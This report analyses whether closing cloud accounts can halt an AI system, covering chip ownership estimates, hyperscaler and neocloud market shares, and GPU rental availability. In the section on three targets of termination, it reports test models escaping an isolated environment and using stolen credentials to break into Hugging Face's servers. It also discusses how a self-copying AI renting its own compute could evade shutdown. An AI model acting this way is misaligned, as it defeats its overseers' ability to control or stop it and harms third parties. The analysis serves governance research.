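# How small GPU clouds, rental marketplaces and decentralized compute networks limit the power to cut off an AI's computing

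## What closing a cloud account does and why the number of providers matters

Most organizations that build or run advanced AI systems rent computers from cloud providers, which keep the machines in data centers and let customers run programs on them over the internet. If a provider closes a customer's account, the customer's programs stop and the customer can no longer reach the machines. Closing an account, or termination, is one of the few ways an outsider can halt an AI system without the cooperation of the people running it. Researchers in AI governance have therefore studied computing power, or "compute", as a possible chokepoint, meaning something that an activity requires and that so few parties control that they can stop the activity. Whether compute is a chokepoint depends partly on the number of providers, because a customer terminated by one can try to rent from another.

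### Chips, owners and renters

Running or training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, most of which can happen at the same time. Accelerators are chips built for this parallel arithmetic. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a published scenario of AI development, describes them as far more effective at it than ordinary processors. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from Nvidia. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Data centers usually install GPUs in servers called nodes, each with eight GPUs joined by fast links.

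The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The research group Epoch AI therefore converts chCounts to H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of a seventh-generation TPU, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of these TPUs make 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures only rated speed, and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter once a model is too big for one chip. A thousand H100e in one hall therefore count the same as a thousand scattered across a hundred basements, even though the hall is much better suited to running a large model.

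Closing a cloud account can cut off only an AI developer that rents its chips from an outside company, and some of the largest developers do. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and both companies owned very little of that hardware. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100e that belong to its own parent company, so no outside provider can close its account.

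The suppliers differ in size and form. Hyperscalers are the largest data-center owners, which in this report means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together they held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Many are young, and The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* lists heavy borrowing among their risks. A company with loans to repay has a strong reason to keep its machines rented. On a rental marketplace, many independent owners offer GPUs to customers, and the platform handles listing and payment. A blockchain compute network is a similar market whose orders, payments or rewards run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, instead of on one company's servers.

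These suppliers also rent from one another. Microsoft gets some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, and Meta has signed deals to rent from Google and CoreWeave. So a customer's provider may have a provider of its own, and either one can cut off the customer's computing.

### What a termination does

The standard terms of a large provider show roughly how quickly it can act. Under its customer agreement, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers' systems, could expose AWS to liability or could be fraudulent. It may also suspend an account for unpaid bills or serious breaches of the agreement. AWS may then terminate the account immediately if the problem can't be fixed, or after 30 days if the customer hasn't fixed it. It can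 also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice.

AWS may also terminate an account immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", a phrase that does not require a court order. A government can also pressure a company's business partners. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to forbid military contractors, and the companies that work with them, to do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have covered any cloud company with a Pentagon contract. The formal notice was narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it applied only where customers used the company's model, Claude, as a direct part of military contracts, Global News reported. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could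 keep working with Anthropic on other projects.

Closing a cloud account can cut customers off from their data as well as their machines. After a termination with 30 days' notice, AWS keeps the data for another 30 days, and customers who have paid what they owe can retrieve it. AWS doesn't promise this after an immediate termination. If the customer runs an AI model, the data may include the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Without a copy elsewhere, the customer could lose the model itself and not only the use of some machines.

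Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe in unusual detail how losing a cloud account affected their company, Railway, which hosts other companies' applications partly on its own machines and partly on Google's and Amazon's. At about 22:20 UTC on May 19, 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account, along with many others. Everything Railway ran at Google stopped, including its databases and its control system. Its machines elsewhere kept running, but they depended on the control system for the routing tables that direct incoming traffic. Stored copies of those tables began to expire at 22:35, and soon nobody could reach any of the applications, wherever they ran.

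Railway had its account back by 22:29, within about ten minutes, but the outage lasted some eight hours because disks, network and servers each needed separate recovery. A suspension can therefore do damage well beyond the provider that imposes it if the customer keeps something essential there. However, other providers can still serve the customer. InfoQ (2026) quoted a Railway customer who had made an emergency move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, by the next day. Railway announced that it would spread its databases across Amazon's machines and its own, so that losing any one cloud would no longer bring down the rest. An operator who expects a termination can make the same preparations.

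### Why compute can be a chokepoint

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. They argue that compute is easier to control than the other inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it has four properties.

- **Detectability.** Large-scale training and deployment take thousands of specialized chips in big, power-hungry buildings. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centers in the class above 100 megawatts in 2023.
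- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, in the crudest case by disconnecting its network cable or its power. Data and algorithms are different, since anyone who has a copy can pass it on at almost no cost.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Nobody can measure talent that way.
- **Supply chain concentration.** Very few companies can make advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines on which the most advanced production relies, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center GPU design. Sastry and colleagues add cloud computing to the list, as a business that a few large providers dominated.

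A trained model scores much worse. Sastry and colleagues rate it low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability, so they prefer monitoring the machines to monitoring the models.

The spread of small providers affects these properties unequally. Chip production still depends on ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, so a GPU in a small cloud comes from the same few factories as one at Microsoft. Only renting, the last link in the supply chain, becomes less concentrated. Individual chips are still quantifiable, but the total gets harder to add up as owners multiply. Big clusters remain detectable whoever owns them, while small sites, which never stood out, become harder to detect.

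Excludability weakens the most because, although every owner can still shut a customer out of its own machines, shutting the customer out of all machines now requires many owners to do the same. As a rough calculation, suppose that each of *n* providers would refuse a certain customer with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The customer finds no machines only if all of them refuse, which has probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 95%, the chance that all refuse is about 77% with five providers and about 8% with fifty.

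The assumption that providers refuse customers independently is weak. Providers are subject to the same laws and see the same news, and some rent from each other, so when one refuses a customer, others are more likely to refuse too. This helps whoever wants the customer stopped. The number *n* counts only providers with enough spare capacity, meaning machines that are not already under contract and that a new customer could rent now. It may be large for someone who needs a single node, but it may well be zero for someone who needs a million H100e at short notice.

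*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) builds on the same properties and proposes a standing role for cloud providers between AI companies and regulators. It compares this role to the ones governments already give airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and banks, which keep records and block illicit payments. Providers would protect the models on their machines from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify customers' identities and activities, and enforce rules by restricting access. For example, a provider could refuse to host an unlicensed model or disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

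Much of this needs no new technology, in their view. Providers already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. They could probably use these to distinguish a large training run from the running of a finished model, and to work out how much compute each used. Providers could not tell what data a customer had trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

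The plan relies on there being few providers. Heim and colleagues point out that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run a bank, which makes oversight manageable for regulators. Every additional company of that size is one more to supervise and trust. If a customer splits a job among several providers, each sees only part of it and may underestimate the customer's size. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that AI work may move to places with laxer oversight unless many countries adopt the scheme.

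### Three targets of termination

Closing an account is a different task depending on whether the target is a large company serving its model under contract, a person running a downloaded or stolen model, or an AI system that has obtained computing power without permission.

A large company is easy to find because its suppliers know it by name and its contracts make the news. It also needs so much compute that few other providers could take it in. However, its contract can slow down a termination. In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic its Colossus 1 data center, with roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release didn't mention this clause and that it was unclear whether the contract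 did. The ordinary terms were slower, with a base period of 180 days and then cancellation at 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

Even an instant cutoff by one provider would not have stopped Claude from running. Those GPUs came to a little under a fifth of what Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025, if each is counted as one H100e, which is probably too low. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that he expected Anthropic to have contingency plans. To stop a company like this entirely, several large suppliers would have to act at about the same time, though there are few enough of them that a government could call them all in one afternoon.

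Someone with a downloaded or stolen model is a much smaller customer and much harder to find. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and thieves may get the weights of other models by hacking or with an insider's help. Training a frontier-class model, one close in ability to the best of its time, takes a vast amount of compute, but Sastry and colleagues stress that running a single copy of a finished model takes relatively little. Users can often shrink the model further to fit cheaper hardware. Sastry and colleagues conclude that it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running such copies, and that compute governance will work less well against small deployments, especially when the weights are freely available. Heim and colleagues' scheme deliberately leaves out such customers, because it focuses on frontier-scale users to avoid burdening everyone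 else. A provider that notices such a customer can easily close the account, but the customer still has the weights. The basic requirements for opening an account at AWS, for instance, are a valid email address and a means of payment. Stricter know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who is renting, would make it harder to open an account only at the providers that apply them.

An AI system that has obtained computing power without permission may have no account to close. Sastry and colleagues raised the possibility in 2024 that future models might pursue unintended goals and spread through networks like a worm. They thought the danger could be greater inside AI companies, where a model might more easily reach its own weights. Something close to this happened in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a "highly isolated" environment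 onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reported that the system had apparently chosen Hugging Face by itself, to get information it needed for a task. The system sought information rather than machines to run on, so the case falls just short of the third target.

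Sastry and colleagues write that the owner of a computer can easily expel hackers after detecting them, and that unusual use of energy or compute could reveal them. That is plausible for one intruder on one set of machines, but if a model has copied itself to several owners' machines, each owner has to discover its own copy. If the system has taken over a customer's account, the provider can suspend that account, since AWS, for one, holds customers responsible for whatever happens under their accounts, authorized or not. The suspension also takes the innocent customer offline. If the system has money and rents computing itself, it looks to the provider like any other small customer, and finding it involves the same difficulties as finding a person with a downloaded model.

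## Who owns the world's AI chips

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, and most owners don't disclose how many they have. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which bases them on chip makers' sales. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five hyperscalers held 71% of that total, up from 63% in early 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate. Google held about 5 million, a quarter of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All other owners outside the five hyperscalers together held about 5.8 million.

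### From sales figures to owners

Analysts can estimate the total number of chips sold by dividing chip makers' reported revenue by the prices that analysts and the press report. Splitting that total among buyers is harder, since Nvidia seldom names its customers and often sells through companies that assemble servers. But Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest cloud and internet customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and at the research firm Omdia have estimated how that half divides. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, about twice the share of Meta, the next largest.

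Epoch AI then compares these shares with what the companies spend on equipment and buildings. If Meta had kept its 11% share of Nvidia's data center sales through 2025, the fraction of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when it was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI considered that implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also estimates that hyperscalers have 3% to 6% more chips than their spending implies, because they pay less per server than smaller clouds do. The chips that Google and Amazon design themselves are easier to assign, since neither company appears to have sold any to outsiders before 2026.

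Epoch AI used power capacity to estimate the chip holdings of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which was 850 megawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI divided the added power by the typical draw of each type of chip on sale at the time. It arrived at 781,000 H100e in operation, or 852,000 including chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on. As a check, the researchers calculated that such a fleet should earn $4.9 billion at market prices, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. They used a similar method for Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, estimating its holdings from the capacity of its two large data centers in the Memphis area.

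Almost every input to these calculations is uncertain, so the researchers use Monte Carlo sampling. They run the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing a random value for every input from its plausible range. According to Epoch AI, the published estimate is the median of the results, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. CoreWeave's range is narrow, from 811,000 to 866,000 H100e, while the range for Google's TPUs is much wider, from 3.1 million to 4.5 million with a median of almost 4 million.

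These ranges cover only the errors the researchers anticipated, and some of their revisions have been large. Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36% in January 2026. In March it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. At Trainium2's rated speed, the difference equals about 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI notes that the totals also leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon, so counting these chips would raise the hyperscalers' share only slightly.

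### The 3.4 million H100e that nobody has itemized

Three of the owners outside the five have estimates of their own, so it is possible to subtract them and see what remains.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | Million H100e |
| --- | --- |
| All AI chips sold | 20.0 |
| Five hyperscalers (71%) | 14.2 |
| Everyone outside the five | 5.8 |
| Chinese companies, official purchases (about 5%) | 1.0 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
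| xAI | 0.55 |
| Everyone else | 3.4 |

The last row is calculated by subtracting large numbers from another large number, so small errors in the rows above can change it a lot. One percentage point in the hyperscalers' share changes the last row by 200,000 H100e. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had inflated the "Other" category by around 1 million H100e. An error of that size would put the last row at about 2.4 million or 4.4 million H100e, depending on its direction.

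A second calculation gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI attributes roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power to owners it doesn't list, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales by the end of 2025 at over 13 million H100e. A quarter of that is about 3.3 million. Both calculations use the same underlying model, so their agreement checks the arithmetic more than the estimate.

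Some of these chips were not yet running. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the machines are working in a data center. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the typical delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two quarters. If small owners install their chips at the same pace as everyone else, between 2.0 million and 2.7 million H100e of the remainder were running.

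Epoch AI lists the kinds of owners that make up the remainder but can't say how much each kind holds. Neoclouds are probably the most important. Besides CoreWeave, Epoch AI names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda and says there are at least dozens more. Other owners are research bodies, such as the US national laboratories, and businesses that buy chips for their own AI work. Only a few owners have published how much computing power they hold. The carmaker Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, and subtracting that leaves a remainder of about 3.3 million.

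The neoclouds' share may be split among many small companies. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. If that is true of computing power, those 15 held less than 850,000 H100e in total, or at most a quarter of the remainder. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips it can't attribute to an owner. If both are right, much of that hardware must belong to even smaller clouds or to clouds outside the US and Europe. Epoch AI also doesn't track which countries the chips are in, so its figures can't show which government could order an owner to cut off a customer.

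### State-backed compute

Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing power that governments outside the US support to strengthen their own countries' AI. The company attributed about 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to such projects, mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. That is roughly $29 billion, based on Nvidia's quarterly accounts. If the same share of all Nvidia chips sold to date went to sovereign projects, they would hold about 2 million H100e, more than half of the unexplained remainder.

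Subtracting those 2 million as a separate item would be a mistake. Epoch AI describes sovereign AI as a marketing term without a clear definition. National governments champion the projects, but companies own most of them, and many of those companies are neoclouds that the remainder already includes. The governments' own contribution can be small. The public money committed to seven planned AI "gigafactories" in Europe is around $1 billion, about one day of Nvidia's data center sales, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

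State backing can still affect whether a customer gets cut off. A state-backed cloud can close an account as quickly as any other company, but a government that promoted the cloud to depend less on foreign suppliers may be reluctant to let a foreign government choose the cloud's customers.

### China and smuggled chips

Chinese companies officially owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest US hyperscalers, and Epoch AI found that their share had been falling. By then Huawei's chips had overtaken Nvidia's as China's main source of AI computing power, at least in rated speed. Nvidia's official sales to China have barely recovered. It shipped its first H200 chips there under a new US license in the quarter to July 2026, and they made up less than 1% of that quarter's data center revenue, The Next Web reported. Nvidia's forecast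 for the last months of 2026 assumes no sales of data center computing to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers also brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia hardware into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. Its median estimate for all Nvidia hardware sold there officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, so smugglers may well have delivered more than Nvidia did. The evidence is patchy. It includes a 2026 US indictment accusing employees of the server maker Supermicro of illegally shipping at least $500 million worth of servers, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion, and an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered.

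Smuggling also lowers the count of chips outside China. The researchers assume that none of the smuggled hardware came from the sales they attribute to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. Most of it seems to have passed through server assemblers and small clouds in Asia. If they are right, the smuggled chips are part of the 3.4 million H100e remainder, and only 1.8 million to 3.1 million H100e of that remainder is still outside China. China's share of the world total would rise from 5% to between 7% and 13%.

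Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips from clouds abroad, which US export rules allowed as of early 2026. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a customer of Oracle. The ownership figures count the chips it rents there as Oracle's, which is appropriate when assessing who can cut off an AI's computing, because Oracle can close ByteDance's account.

### Owners and users

Knowing who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The table gives Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of compute for the five developers that had the most at the end of 2025, along with the main owners of the chips. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI's AI business.

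| Developer | Median use, million H100e | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

OpenAI's figure is one of the better supported. The company disclosed that its data centers' power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the researchers converted this into chips much as they did for CoreWeave. Epoch AI's documentation also includes a separate estimate of 1.64 million H100e, calculated from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025. Anthropic's figure depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. The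 researchers allowed for a larger error because OpenAI may be biased about a competitor.

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e. That is less than a third of all chips sold, or 38% of those in operation if chips were installed three months after sale. The rest ran other workloads, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, smaller developers' models, and open-weight models.

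Ownership figures can overstate or understate a terminated customer's options. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e but had no cloud business as of early 2026, so none of its hardware was on the rental market. CoreWeave rents out its hardware, but OpenAI, Meta and, since 2026, Anthropic already have some of it under contract. Microsoft also decides who gets an account on the machines it rents from neoclouds, so the hyperscalers may control a larger share of accounts than of chips.

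A data center and the chips in it can have different owners. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing hardware and OpenAI uses it, but the infrastructure company Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. Oracle could cut OpenAI off by closing its account. The site's owners could in principle shut off the power, but that would also cut off Oracle, which pays them rent.

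Some of the largest renters are starting to buy chips. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of Google's TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, said it aimed to deliver one gigawatt's worth in 2026. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 600,000 chips, which would be about 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic would own these chips, so a cloud provider could not take them away. But other companies may still run the building, and Epoch AI links the order to a data center that the neocloud Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic.

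OpenAI and Anthropic may also leave fewer chips for everyone else. They used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and their use has been growing faster than the total. As an illustration, Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's supply triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Nobody expects these growth rates to hold exactly, but companies that want a million chips compete for the same hardware as customers who want eight. GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI published the calculation in May.

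### Whether ownership is fragmenting

The number of providers has almost certainly grown, since neoclouds are mostly new companies and there are now dozens of them. Yet the hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The world's supply roughly tripled during 2025, so a small cloud could double its fleet that year and still lose market share. The supply must have been around 6.7 million H100e at the start of 2025. Even if everyone outside the five hyperscalers still held 37% of it, as in early 2024, they had about 2.5 million. By the end of the year they had 5.8 million.

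Google's and Amazon's own chips account for part of the hyperscalers' lead. The five hyperscalers owned around 60% of all Nvidia computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with 71% of the total from all makers. Most of the difference comes from Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which small clouds couldn't buy until Anthropic's order. Nvidia has invested in neoclouds and helped them grow because it doesn't want a few buyers to dominate its market.

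Nvidia's accounts suggest that the trend changed in 2026. Nvidia divides its data center revenue between "Hyperscale", which it defines as the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and everyone else. The hyperscale share rose from 48% in early 2024 to 69% in the quarter to October 2025, according to Nvidia's latest quarterly table. It then fell to 57% in the quarter to April 2026 and 55% in the next. In August 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that customers outside the hyperscale group would make up roughly half of the data center business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Between August and October those customers bought $47.5 billion worth, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. That was 44% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data center total, still short of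 half, and leaves the hyperscale share at 56%.

Companies can move between the two groups. In mid-2026 Nvidia moved one company into the hyperscale group because the company's business model had changed, and revised the earlier quarters to match. This raised the hyperscale share for the quarter ending in April 2026 from 50% to 57%. SpaceX would fit the description, since it had begun renting its data centers to other AI companies, but Nvidia hasn't named the company. Nvidia's hyperscale group is therefore not the same as Epoch AI's group of five.

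Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and took in $62.3 billion from data centers in the closest fiscal quarter, or roughly $21,000 per H100e. Customers outside the hyperscale group spent $120 billion between February and October 2026, enough to buy about 5.7 million H100e at that price. In those nine months, they may have bought about as much computing power as everyone outside the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025.

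The hyperscalers were also buying heavily, and their share of ownership has probably changed little. If each chip maker's market share is the same as in late 2025, the hyperscalers' own chips make up about 27% of new computing power. They also account for 56% of Nvidia's sales, which adds about 37 percentage points, and they buy most of AMD's small output. In total, they get about two-thirds of new supply, slightly less than the 71% they already had. On these figures, their share stopped rising in 2026 and may have begun to fall, but Epoch AI has not yet published the 2026 ownership shares that would confirm this.

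How fragmented the market looks therefore depends on the size of the customer. At the end of 2025, a company as large as OpenAI would have needed twice CoreWeave's fleet, or half of the 3.4 million H100e remainder, to leave the hyperscalers altogether. For a customer who wants a single node of eight H100s, the same remainder equals about 425,000 such nodes, held by an unknown number of owners.

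## Smaller GPU clouds and how much they have to rent

A customer that loses its account with one provider can rent only machines that nobody else has reserved. Companies outside the five hyperscalers own enough chips in total to serve almost any such customer, but neoclouds, which probably own most of those chips, try to sell their capacity years ahead, partly because their lenders insist on it.

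### From chip order to rental contract

A new neocloud needs chips, and when they are scarce, Nvidia largely decides who gets them. It has a good reason to favor small clouds. Tunguz (2026) points out in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that hyperscalers spend $60.1 billion a quarter on Nvidia hardware while designing chips to replace it, whereas neoclouds design none. Nvidia has also committed to $32 billion of cloud and data center leases directly with neoclouds. But in November 2026, Nvidia's Colette Kress said the company would be selective about further support and that she expected operators to bring their own capital and buildings that already have power.

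The chips cost far more than a young company earns. CoreWeave expects revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026 and capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Companies like this cover the difference with corporate debt, loans secured on assets, share sales, supplier credit and customer prepayments, according to SiliconANGLE. In the third quarter of 2026, customers paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance, more than its operating cash flow, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Interest cost the company $846 million that quarter, or 23% of revenue. Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026) reports that the company has ruled out, for now, new borrowing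 that isn't backed by a particular asset.

The neocloud also needs a building. According to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, a landlord usually owns the site and its power supply, and the neocloud holds a lease. The neocloud then depends on the landlord's schedule. In 2025 CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because a partner delivered data center space late, according to Structure Research.

Rental contracts range from an hour to five years. The most detailed account is *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also brokers GPU rentals. Customers can rent on demand, usually by the hour, or for a few weeks. Runpod and Lambda specialize in these short rentals, but many other providers offer them only on capacity left over from longer contracts. Startups and smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. The largest AI companies sign for four or five years and take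 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Contracts of at least six months make up most of the market by volume.

Neoclouds prefer the longest contracts because each one replaces dozens of smaller sales and lets them take out a loan of the same length against it. SemiAnalysis reports that most banks still know little about the business and lend only if a customer with a strong credit rating has signed up or guaranteed the deal. A neocloud that borrows this way has to find its main customer before it can pay for the chips.

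### The companies and their growth

The largest neoclouds after CoreWeave include Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Core Scientific. Buteau also names Fluidstack, IREN, Runpod, Voltage Park and Vultr. Core Scientific began as a bitcoin miner, and several other cryptocurrency miners, which already have buildings and power, are also becoming neoclouds. Customers come to neoclouds for specialized AI hardware, and sometimes to keep data in the country because the law requires it or their government wants it, according to ABI Research's *The State of Neocloud* (2025).

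Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* estimates that neoclouds had revenue of a little over $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025. The firm's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts their fourth-quarter revenue at $9 billion, more than three times that of a year earlier, and their revenue for all of 2025 at more than $25 billion. Some of that revenue came from AI platforms and data center space, so the total isn't a direct measure of how much GPU capacity neoclouds have to rent.

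Neoclouds kept growing in 2026. By the second quarter, nine of them were among the 40 largest cloud providers, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). CoreWeave's revenue reached $3.66 billion in the third quarter, up 168% from a year earlier. That was only 2% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, compared with 26% for AWS, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

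Forecasts of neocloud revenue in 2030 differ widely. Synergy expects revenue to grow by 58% a year and approach $400 billion in 2031, which implies about $250 billion in 2030. Its earlier forecast for 2030 was almost $180 billion. Gartner, another research firm, expects neoclouds to have 20% of a $267 billion market for AI clouds in 2030, according to ServerNews' *Gartner* (2026), which would be only about $53 billion. Neoclouds already had annualized revenue of $36 billion at the end of 2025, so either Gartner is counting a narrower market or it expects growth to slow very sharply.

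More revenue may not mean more companies. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation. Gibson (2026) reports in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* that the research firm GlobalData also thinks neoclouds without strong financial backing will have to merge or find a buyer. Each merger leaves a customer who has been cut off with one fewer provider to try.

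### How many chips are free

In early 2026 almost no GPUs were available to rent. SemiAnalysis found on-demand rental sold out for every type of GPU, and half of the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had nothing available. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single nodes. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to come online before August or September. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz. Compute brokers told Contrary Research, anecdotally, that demand exceeded supply by 50 to 1.

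Prices rose with demand. SemiAnalysis' index shows the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rising almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Epoch AI puts the rise in GPU rents during 2026 at about 30%, measured from a later starting date. On-demand prices reflect the shortage poorly because providers change them only occasionally. A customer who needed a machine the same day was more likely to find none available than to find a high price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists short-term rental as sold out from February through April.

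The market was still tight in October. H100s were renting for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual neocloud transactions, while the median price advertised by 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A terminated customer could therefore have asked at least 34 companies, but an advertised price doesn't mean that a machine is available.

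A few very large customers rent much of the capacity. Microsoft was short of GPUs for its own cloud and signed a multibillion-dollar deal with CoreWeave in 2023, according to Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026). In 2024 Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue. CoreWeave has since added other large customers, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had $132.5 billion of contracted work still to deliver, about ten times its expected revenue for the year. Gibson reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. Together, these commitments are more than three times what all neoclouds earned in 2025. Lambda is known for short rentals, so its deal may leave less capacity for customers without a contract, unless all of Anthropic's machines are new.

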